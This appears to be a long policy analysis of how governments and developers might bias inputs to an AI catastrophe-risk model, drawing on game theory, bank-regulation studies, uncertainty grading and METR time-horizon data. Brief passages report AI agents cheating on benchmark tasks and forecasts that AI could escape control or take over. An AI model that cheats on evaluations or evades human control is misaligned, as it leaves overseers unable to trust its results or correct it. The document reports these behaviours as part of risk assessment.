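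The frontrunner has a similar motive. If the laggard's estimate of the harm rises above about 3.6, a mutual pause becomes stable, and the frontrunner gets an 88% chance of a safe win, better than it could do by racing. The frontrunner may therefore want its rival to believe the harm would be enormous, even if it tells a safety panel the harm would be modest.

A party can encourage a pause without changing the catastrophe estimate. For equal states, if the winner's advantage is cut from 1 to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. If the uncertainty doubles, each state would pause whatever its rival did at a cost of about 2.2 instead of 8.9. Arguments that the technology may not work, or that coming second would be tolerable, can affect a race as much as arguments about extinction.

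The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, because in the model each state chooses only once, between two options, and one of the states eventually builds the system even if both pause. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Their affiliation doesn't affect the algebra, but an examiner should check the paper's 15% as carefully as a figure from any other interested party.

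### What an interested party's figure can tell a panel

A panel that knows a government's motive can't recover the truth just by correcting for it, for example by adding ten points to every estimate of p from a state that wants p low. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) explains why. In its model, a well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Sending the message doesn't itself make the sender better or worse off, and the receiver can't check it. Economists call this cheap talk.

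If the panel added ten points, the government would subtract another ten, and so on. In equilibrium, the government can therefore send only vague messages, in effect reporting which of several ranges the truth lies in. The messages can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar.

In a simple version of the model, the government knows the true p, and the panel considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. If the government wants the panel to settle on a figure ten points below the truth, it can credibly convey at most whether p is above or below 70%. Even if its submission puts p at 12.4%, the panel may learn only that p is below 70%. If the government wanted a figure only five points too low, it could credibly convey which of three ranges p falls in. If it wanted a figure 25 or more points too low, the panel would learn nothing from it.

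How a party can mislead the panel depends on whether the panel can check its evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which a party can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Free inputs are closer to cheap talk. Anchored inputs are closer to verifiable disclosure, so the examiner's main worry with them is that a party has withheld a test result.

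Most submissions will include data that everyone accepts and an argument about how to interpret them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies persuaders who can't change the data but can propose ways to interpret them. The audience adopts whichever interpretation makes the known facts most likely, so a persuader can't win with one that fits badly when a better-fitting one is on offer.

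This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a false story can fit the record better than the true one. In their example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who thinks the chance of success was the same throughout, and who began with no view about what it was, should put the next company's chance at 57%. The entrepreneur argues that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count, which raises the figure to 80%. Even if the investor's original view is correct, the entrepreneur's story gives the observed record a probability of 8.3%, compared with 1.7% under the investor's view.

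A developer could make the same argument about safety tests. If a system failed two rounds and passed the next three, the developer could say that it adopted a new training method after the second round, so the earlier failures are irrelevant. This may well be true, but the examiner needs evidence of the change other than the test scores, such as a dated record showing that the developer adopted the method before it saw the improvement.

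More data may not help, since a longer record gives persuaders more points at which to claim that everything changed. Data limit persuasion when they have only one sensible reading. Inviting a rival state to argue the other side may not help either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes persuaders towards stories that fit the past too closely, which leaves the audience's views almost unchanged. Persuaders also do better when they can tell different audiences different stories in private, so the panel has reason to ask for one public submission.

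The model's audience is more naive than a professional examiner, because it never comes up with its own explanations and ignores that the persuader chose an explanation after seeing the data. The main results still hold in versions of the model with more sceptical audiences.

### What happened when banks and governments supplied their own figures

An examiner can't change what depends on a government's figure to see whether the figure changes, but German bank regulation accidentally created something close to that experiment. Under rules introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs its losses. Regulators approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans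 but not others.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared different banks' estimates, for the same firm in the same year, of the chance that the firm would default within a year. Estimates that determined a bank's required capital were 22–29% lower than those that didn't, which reduced the capital required by 12.5–17.5%. Across all the loans under the new approach, replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

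The banks probably knew these loans were riskier than they reported, because the interest rates they charged tracked defaults better than their official estimates did. The underestimates were also largest where the banks had most to gain. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, though they accept that other explanations are possible.

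The downward bias in banks' default estimates was larger for loans made after the reform. In 2009, banks underestimated default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a loan moved to the new rules, so an examiner looking only for suspicious revisions would have missed the bias.

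Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, instead compared different banks' risk estimates for the same loan at the same time, using data that a US programme collects on large loans shared by several banks. Among the 15 banks studied from 2010 to 2013, those with less capital tended to report lower risk. The gap in estimated default probability was up to one percentage point.

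This could have an honest explanation, since a bank that worries less about risk might both hold less capital and make lower estimates. Plosser and Santos therefore controlled for each bank's lasting characteristics and looked only at how its capital and estimates changed over time. The pattern remained, and it was stronger for privately held borrowers, where banks have more discretion. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well. The effect on required capital is less certain. The 2014 draft calculates that the gap could change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets, on which the requirement depends, by 33%, while slides presenting *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a maximum of 20%.

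Governments have shown a similar bias in their economic forecasts. Eurozone members are supposed to keep their budget deficits below 3% of GDP. In *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, Frankel and Schreger (2013) found that official forecasts leaned towards optimism, especially in booms and when a government was already over the limit. These over-limit governments systematically forecast a rapid improvement that didn't happen.

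*Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* describes the wider research, which compared official forecasts of growth and budget balances with the outcomes in 24 countries (up to 34 in some cases), mostly between 1999 and 2011. The bias was larger in three-year forecasts than in shorter ones. Until the crisis of 2010, most euro countries that were over the limit predicted every year that they would get back under it. Frankel and Schreger call this wishful thinking, but their comparison can't show how much of it was deliberate. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution produced the forecasts.

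No published case seems to show a state shading an AI risk input. This is weak evidence about whether states would do it, because they have put forward few testable figures and little has depended on those figures so far. Judging from the banking and budget studies, some shading is likely once permission to continue a project depends on the numbers, but the studies don't show how much. Researchers could compare bank and budget estimates with actual loan defaults and year-end results, whereas there might never be an outcome that shows an estimate of p to be false.

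### Telling strategy from belief

The bank studies suggest three tests an examiner could apply to a state's figures. One is whether a figure moves with the state's interest when that interest changes, for instance if its estimate of p falls once it takes the lead from its rival. The state may also have learned something about how these systems behave by taking the lead, so the examiner should ask what it learned.

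Another check is whether a party gives different values in different forums. In the German study, the interest rates banks charged provided a second estimate of risk, and the banks would lose money if it was wrong. For a government, the equivalents are its defence plans, its procurement rules and the estimates it gives its own legislature. The examiner has to check that both figures measure the same thing, since the same belief can produce a 10% chance over two years and a 40% chance over ten.

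The last check is whether the value changes without new evidence. A state that halves its estimate of d a month after the panel announces a threshold should be able to point to a study or test that persuaded it. A change without new evidence isn't proof of tuning, because a government can also change its mind after rereading old evidence or after an election brings in different people. Passing this check doesn't clear a party either, as the German banks' unrevised estimates show.

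Officials may sincerely believe even a badly distorted figure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of a dangerous AI system are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction, and that this complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk. An official who thinks this way would submit the same low p to every forum.

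President Trump's positions between September and November 2026 show how little these tests can establish without numbers. His September post dismissed every guardrail except a strong and smart president. That view serves the interests of the frontrunner, whose companies would be among the first to face any rules, but a president who sincerely prefers personal judgement to rules could also hold it. His tone varied between forums, since he dismissed guardrails in the public post but agreed with Xi to discuss AI's risks. The two are compatible, because someone can oppose binding rules and still want a way to contact Beijing in an emergency. There is also no clear change of estimate to explain, because staying out of the Paris Declaration fits the September post and none of these positions gives a value for p, d or any other input. The positions are evidence of what the administration wants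 from regulation, but on their own they don't show that it shaded an estimate of risk.

Other leaders' statements deserve the same caution. Xi's call in Shenzhen for more coordination on AI safety suits a state trying to catch up. Burnham's warning that AI could escape human control suits a government promoting its own AI compact. Burnham could at least cite the AI Security Institute's letter, but the institute belongs to the same government, so an examiner would still want to see the test results behind the letter.

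## Grading how firmly evidence holds an input in place

An examiner who knows which way a party would like to move an input still needs to know how far the party could move it before anyone could prove the value wrong. That depends on the evidence behind the input. The range of expert estimates is a poor guide, because experts can agree closely on a number that none of them has good grounds for.

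### Spread and strength

If ten experts all put an input between 9% and 11%, but each took the figure from the same essay, their narrow range rests on little knowledge. A town's rainfall can swing by half from one year to the next, but forecasters with a century of records know how much it varies. Risk analysts call natural variation like the rainfall's aleatory uncertainty. They call a lack of knowledge like the experts' epistemic uncertainty, and it is the only one of the two that research can reduce.

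In 1990, Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed NUSAP, a system for reporting a number together with its quality. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen, 2005, *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments*). The numeral and unit give the figure, and the spread gives its range. The assessment is an expert's judgement of the figure's reliability, and the pedigree is a set of scores for how people arrived at it. Funtowicz and Ravetz's pedigree scheme for research results scores each criterion from 0 to 4. On the data criterion, historical or field records score 3 and an expert's guess scores 0. On the consensus criterion, a result that all colleagues "but cranks" accept scores 4, and one that divides competing schools scores 2.

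An analyst can then plot every input on a diagnostic diagram, with pedigree on one axis and leverage (influence on the result) on the other. The most worrying inputs have low pedigree and high leverage, a region Kloprogge and colleagues call the danger zone. A high-leverage input needs less attention if good measurements would expose a false value.

*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar separation for AI, in which evaluators report each probability with a grade of strong, moderate or weak for the knowledge behind it. A weak grade is not a criticism of the evaluators, since a careful team with little data may do better work than a team that has plenty of data but hides its assumptions. In the area the paper reviews, fairness tests of AI hiring tools, current practice falls well short of this recommendation. Only one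 of 21 common metrics could express uncertainty as a probability, and three-quarters of the results had no estimate of variability.

SaferAI's method does better on spread because its experts give ranges, but Murray and colleagues note that these ranges cover only the expert's uncertainty within the bounds of the model. A narrow range is therefore not evidence that the model itself is sound.

### Six criteria for a doubtful assumption

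Analysts have to make assumptions where knowledge is lacking, and Kloprogge and colleagues adapted NUSAP to grade them. An analyst's choice may reflect political preferences, training in one discipline, a taste for certain methods, or a shortage of time. Nobody can work out afterwards how much each of these influenced the choice, partly because analysts are not fully aware of them. The scores therefore measure only how much room the analyst had to choose, so they can show that a government was free to tune an input but not that it did.

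| Criterion | Score of 2 | Score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | Limits on time, money or data hardly affected the choice | Without those limits, the analyst would have assumed something totally different |
| Plausibility | The assumption is plausible | It is fictive or speculative |
| Choice space | Hardly any alternatives existed | There were ample alternatives |
| Agreement among peers | Many other analysts would have assumed the same | Few would have |
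| Agreement among stakeholders | Many affected parties would have assumed the same | Few would have |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views and interests | The choice is hardly sensitive to them | The choice is sensitive to them |

A score of 1 falls in between. A seventh score measures how much an assumption influences the result, from 0 if it largely determines the final figure to 2 if it has only a local effect. After testing the method, the team recommended a five-point scale, and later guidance from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, uses one that runs from 0 to 4.

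The full procedure has seven steps:

1. List the assumptions, including the unstated ones.
2. Rank them by their influence on the result.
3. Score the most important ones on the six criteria.
4. Pick out the weak links, which combine low scores with high influence.
5. Work out why each weak link scored badly and whether a better assumption is available.
6. Revise the assessment, or run it again with alternative assumptions.
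7. Tell readers which assumptions matter and how far the result depends on them.

Choice space and sensitivity to interests are the most useful criteria for an examiner looking for strategic choices. Choice space shows whether a party had other values to pick from, and sensitivity shows whether it had a reason to prefer one of them.

### The Dutch trial

Kloprogge and colleagues tried the method on two forecasts in the fifth Dutch Environmental Outlook, which a government agency published in 2000. One forecast was about the length of the growing season, and the other was about deaths and emergency hospital admissions linked to ozone. The team listed assumptions from documents and interviews, and experts at a four-hour workshop extended the lists to 23 assumptions for the growing season and 24 for ozone.

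The growing-season group cut its list to 7 key assumptions and the ozone group cut its list to 14. The scores then picked out four weak links in each forecast. (The summary of the Dutch report gives 4 key assumptions for ozone, but those are the weak links.)

The ozone group listed 14 assumptions and the growing-season group listed 7 because their procedures differed. The growing-season group went through its list together and stopped at seven. In the ozone group, each member named seven assumptions, and every assumption named went on the list. The ozone group's facilitator had told members they could rank by policy relevance as well as influence. As a result, the assumption that emissions abroad would be the same in both economic scenarios ranked second, despite a middling influence score.

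Eight people scored the growing-season assumptions, but five scored the ozone ones because three others cancelled. Some of the scorers had worked on the outlook they were grading. Each group's facilitator also gave scores and was one of the method's three designers. Scores varied more when people filled in their cards without first discussing each criterion. Kloprogge and colleagues concluded that the results can depend on who is in the group and how the facilitator runs it, though the groups were too small to measure by how much. PBL also lists the choice of experts as a possible source of bias. A government that picks the graders could therefore improve an input's grade without producing new evidence.

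Averaging the six criteria can also hide what an examiner most needs to see, as three of the ozone assumptions show.

| Assumption | Plausibility | Choice space | Peers | Sensitivity to interests | Average of all six | Influence (0 is strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only uncertainty in ozone's effect on health is in the relative risk | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Changes in the mix of pollutants won't alter ozone's relative risk | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
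| Harm rises in a straight line with the dose | 1.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Only the assumption in the top row counted as a weak link. All five scorers thought the assumption about the mix of pollutants was speculative, and it strongly influenced the result. It stayed out of the danger zone mainly because analysts had few alternatives and all five scorers thought many of their peers would have assumed the same. The straight-line assumption had many alternatives and was sensitive to the analyst's interests, which are the warning signs of a strategic choice, but agreement among peers again raised its average.

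An assumption can be shared by a whole field and still be a guess. For example, AI risk modellers who rely on test results tend to assume that the tests reveal everything a system can do. An examiner should therefore read the six scores separately. The Dutch team's diagrams help because they show the lowest and highest score on each criterion, so disagreement stays visible.

Workshop members found it hard to score agreement among stakeholders because they had to guess what other people would think. Kloprogge and colleagues relay one remedy, which is to let stakeholders choose an expert they trust to take part for them. In a shared AI assessment, each government could nominate one grader.

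### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Pedigree scores measure how good the evidence is, but not which way it points. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes figures that measure both, drawing on a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory. Lohn works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so your belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6. At most four faces can have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. The difference, 3/6, is your ignorance, which comes from the three unseen faces. Someone who insisted on a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three seen faces has a star.

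Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it, and ignorance is the difference between plausibility and belief. When ignorance is zero, belief and plausibility both equal the ordinary probability.

A single probability hides these differences. Two experts might both put catastrophe at 25%. One has evidence worth 25% for it and 75% against, and no ignorance, so plausibility is also 25%. The other has evidence worth 0.1% for it and 0.3% against, and is ignorant about the rest. The ratio of evidence for to evidence against is the same, but plausibility is 99.7%. A government would probably want to build more safeguards in the first case and do more research in the second. Lohn also shows that two groups whose probabilities differ 250-fold could have the same belief in catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against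 it and how much they don't know.

The difficulty starts when an analyst combines several experts' answers. In Lohn's example, one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. The result depends on how the analyst treats the remaining 85% and 80%, and on the rule for combining the two answers.

| What the remainder means | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
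| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager's | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

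If the remainder is ignorance, the case for catastrophe fails only when both experts' evidence fails. The chance of that is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which leaves a belief of 32%. Neither expert has offered evidence against catastrophe, so plausibility stays at 100%.

If each expert's remaining weight counts as evidence against catastrophe, the combined weight on both experts predicting catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3%, and the weight on both predicting no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%. The other 29% is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 3/71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which keeps belief at 3% and raises plausibility to 32%.

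In the last three rows, the analyst gives each expert's opinion a weight of 30% and treats the other 70% as ignorance. Dempster's and Yager's rules then nearly agree, because little conflict remains. Both produce a higher belief than either expert's own discounted figure (4.5% and 6%), because they assume the experts' evidence is independent and count each opinion as support for the other. Logarithmic pooling is for experts who have read the same evidence and interpreted it differently, and its result falls between their two figures.

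Most AI experts read much the same research, so an analyst who treats them as independent will count the same evidence repeatedly. If ten experts are each 15% confident, Dempster's rule gives a combined belief of 80% when the remaining 85% is treated as ignorance, and about 3 in 100 million when it is treated as evidence against. A party that could choose the method after seeing the experts' answers could get almost any result it wanted.

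A state could also argue about which figure to compare with the risk threshold. If 1% of the evidential weight supports catastrophe, 9% counts against it and 90% is assigned to ignorance, the probability is 10%, belief is 1% and plausibility is 91%. A frontrunner would want the threshold to apply to belief, and a laggard would want it to apply to plausibility when the panel reviews the frontrunner's project.

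These figures also become less informative as a model multiplies more terms. If each of four terms had a belief of 10% and a plausibility of 90%, and the evidence on each were independent, the belief in catastrophe would be 0.01% and the plausibility 66%, a range too wide to guide most decisions.

Lohn accepts that the combination rules can give strange results and that experts may be less accurate with unfamiliar measures than with probabilities, but puts understanding and communicating risk ahead of accuracy. Murray and colleagues also considered Dempster–Shafer methods, but chose ordinary probabilities partly because the alternatives can require heavy computation.

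Lohn's simplest recommendation is the most useful to an examiner, and it needs no combination rule. Lohn recommends asking for the strength of the evidence for and against an outcome, as well as its probability. A state that submits a low probability of misalignment then has to say whether it has evidence of safety or only lacks evidence of danger.

### A grading card

Pedigree scores and belief figures are both opinions about evidence, and they may come from someone with a stake in the result. An examiner can reduce that problem by asking about facts where possible. Four questions cover most of what makes a false value hard to defend.

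| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the input now? | Existing data rule out most of the values that a party might prefer | The value rests on judgement, or the data fit widely different values |
| Can someone other than the interested party measure it? | An outsider can repeat the measurement without relying on the party's data | Only the party has the system or the records |
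| Does the measurement concern the quantity in the model? | It measures that quantity directly | It measures a stand-in |
| Would a false value come to light in time? | The error would appear before the decision becomes hard to reverse | It would appear too late, or never |

The question of who can measure the input comes from the same concern as the sensitivity criterion, but it is easier to answer because graders can find out whether an outside laboratory has had access to the system. They may disagree about how far a developer's interests influenced its choice.

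Stand-ins are common even in mature fields. The Dutch ozone forecast used the average concentration across squares 50 kilometres wide to represent the ozone people breathe. In AI risk models, benchmark scores stand in for what attackers could achieve with a system, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark's tasks often overlap imperfectly with a step in an attack. Even when a stand-in is precise, public and independently checked, a party may still be free to choose how to translate it into the model's input. Stand-ins are also often the easiest thing for outsiders to measure, so independently checked evidence may still fail on relevance.

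Timing matters because an error found after the decision can't change it. Anyone will be able to measure the growing season in 2050, but the Dutch outlook informed a four-year policy plan. SaferAI's falsification test offers a way to check by experiment whether errors would be caught in time. If experienced reviewers can't tell a planted value from a genuine one, they are unlikely to catch a government's distorted figure before the panel decides.

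Graders should answer each of the four questions with yes, partly or no, and give a reason. They should keep the answers separate, because averaging them would repeat the problem in the Dutch scores. An input with four yeses is anchored. If the answer to the question about measuring it now is no, the input is free on present evidence, however confident the experts are. Any input that depends on a value judgement gets a no to that question. Distorting a free input may still be risky if events will soon show the truth, because the party's later submissions would lose credibility.

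When the answers are mixed, the examiner can use them to decide what to ask for. If only the interested party can measure an input, the remedy is outside access to the system. If the measurement is of a stand-in, the party needs to supply a study linking that stand-in to the quantity in the model. If errors would appear too late, the panel can ask for interim predictions it can check sooner, or make its approval temporary.

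The card is practical for the six inputs, but less so for a full model with dozens. PBL warns that NUSAP suits only simple calculations with few parameters, and doubts that any method can handle the uncertainty in complicated ones well. In a longer model, graders can grade only the high-leverage inputs. They should answer before seeing the values the parties have submitted, and date their answers, because benchmarks become less useful over time.

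## Timelines to dangerous capability

Estimating the timelines input, h, requires three numbers: how capable the best systems are now, how fast they are improving, and how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous. Researchers increasingly measure the first two, although with large errors. The risk model's builders choose the third, and their choice can move the predicted date by years.

### How METR measures capability

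The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the AI is often several times faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them. The AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

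GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The top of that interval is about 13 times the bottom, or nearly four doublings, which is about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

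METR added an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in May, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

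The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, including the uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might bias the doubling time, and the reanalysis could not test for this.

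Analysts' ordinary choices matter too. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Cheating is another problem. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

Even a steady doubling time doesn't guarantee steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. A trend line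 through such a measure can still predict the next score, but it can't show how much more dangerous a system has become.

### Tests and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, unlike much real work. Its testers also lack the background an employee would have, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might finish much sooner.

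In its original study, METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, their performance fell substantially when METR judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. Most jobs also require dealing with other people, which METR's tasks don't. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals may change during the work and people may disagree about whether the result is any good. A high score on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that a system could do a whole job.

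OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on the company's research. The estimated success rates rose quickly between March and October 2026:

| Human time the task would take | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The horizon at a success rate of around a quarter to a third had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

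Agents can handle only much shorter tasks at 80% success than at 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that they reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicted. Some of the gap comes from METR's use of people new to the task, which researchers had thought might account for a factor of up to ten. The rest suggests that benchmarks overstate how reliably AI does real research. A party can support a later or earlier date by choosing whether to quote the 80% or the 50% figures.

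### Turning a horizon into a date

If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the time to reach a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings needed, log₂(target ÷ present horizon). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. More recent readings of METR's original plot give a doubling time of four months. The table uses doubling times of four and seven months, and targets of a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

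| Starting horizon | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR tasks, 50% success) | 14 to 24 | 28 to 49 |
| 4 hours (METR tasks, 80% success) | 22 to 38 | 36 to 63 |
| 2 hours (OpenAI research, about 50% success) | 26 to 45 | 40 to 70 |
| 16 minutes (OpenAI research, 80% success) | 37 to 65 | 51 to 90 |

The 16-hour starting point is the limit of what METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably, and the best systems have probably passed it. Naam cites an estimate of 30 to 40 hours, which Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, based on Anthropic's own capability index. Starting from 35 hours at 50% success would bring the 2,000-hour target forward to between 23 and 41 months. The two-hour starting point is a rough reading of OpenAI's October results.

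Going from 16 hours to 2,000 (a working year) takes about seven doublings, and going to 167 (a working month) takes about three and a half. Choosing the lower target therefore roughly halves the wait, with the same measurements. If a panel were assessing the next two years, then at either doubling time the 16-hour row would put the working-month target inside the period and the working-year target outside it. By choosing the target, a party could argue for an h near 1 or well below a half without disputing any test result.

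The constant doubling time is also an assumption. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling might take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, seven doublings would take 21 months instead of 28. Experienced forecasters have already underestimated the growth. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought that forecast was much too conservative.

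Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that progress clearly accelerated on several measures of capability, apparently starting with the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Where danger begins

Someone has to choose the time horizon at which an AI system counts as dangerous, because no measurement shows that danger begins at 167 hours, 2,000 hours or any other horizon. A dispute about Anthropic shows how much room for judgment remains even after a detailed investigation.

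Anthropic set its threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then let METR spend 11 weeks examining the claim from inside the company. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.) According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

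Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on how much of the speed-up counts. METR attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI. If all of the speed-up counts, the central estimate is 2, which is at the threshold. If only AI's contribution counts, the figure is about 1.8, just under it. METR's estimate also covers mainly tasks that are easy to measure, so a developer could argue that its research as a whole has sped up less.

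Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). That concern may be genuine, but Anthropic also benefits from staying under the capability threshold, and it decides what the public sees.

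### How the choice of milestone moves the date

In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A hypothetical survey of forecasters might give a median date of 2050 for a broader milestone, AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The two dates wouldn't contradict each other, because a system could run experiments and write code for an AI laboratory long before it outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and therapists. OpenAI's date is also a goal, while the survey's would be a forecast.

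Looser definitions can put a milestone in the past. The AI newsletter Latent Space reported that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and describes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there. That definition would be close to the one in the imagined survey if it required AI to match the top tenth of professionals at every such task.

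| Milestone | Date given | What kind of statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | Already here | Brockman's announcement at a product launch |
| An "intelligence explosion", with AI rapidly improving AI | 2027 | Forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted by Mother Jones |
| An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | OpenAI's goal |

Suppose a panel is assessing a frontrunner's project over the period to 2030. The frontrunner could cite the survey's 2050 date and submit a low h, while the laggard cites OpenAI's goal of March 2028 and submits a high one. Both would be quoting accurately, but neither date is the one the panel needs. A cyberattack scenario needs a system that can find and exploit software flaws, and a loss-of-control scenario might need one that can do AI research unaided. Neither needs AI that is better than people at every office job, so a date for that milestone would probably be too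 late for most catastrophe scenarios. OpenAI's date could be too early, since a company can miss its own deadline. Someone whose median forecast is 2050 may also think there is a sizeable chance by 2030, which the median alone doesn't show.

An examiner should ask what a system must be able to do for the modeled scenario to happen, and reject any forecast of a different milestone unless the party can justify converting it into a forecast of that capability.

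### Why the direction of tuning is ambiguous

A low h helps a frontrunner get its project approved, but the frontrunner can also cite fast progress as a reason to go ahead. If dangerous capability is two years away, a six-month pause uses up a quarter of the remaining time and might let a rival take the lead. If it is twenty years away, the same pause hardly matters. A government set on continuing can therefore argue either that there is no danger yet or that it has no time to pause.

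Short timelines also support the opposite policy. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, predicted that progress could become fast enough for AI systems to take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mother Jones describes forecasts of disaster within months as outliers, and says most people in AI safety who expect extreme risks think they are a few years away.

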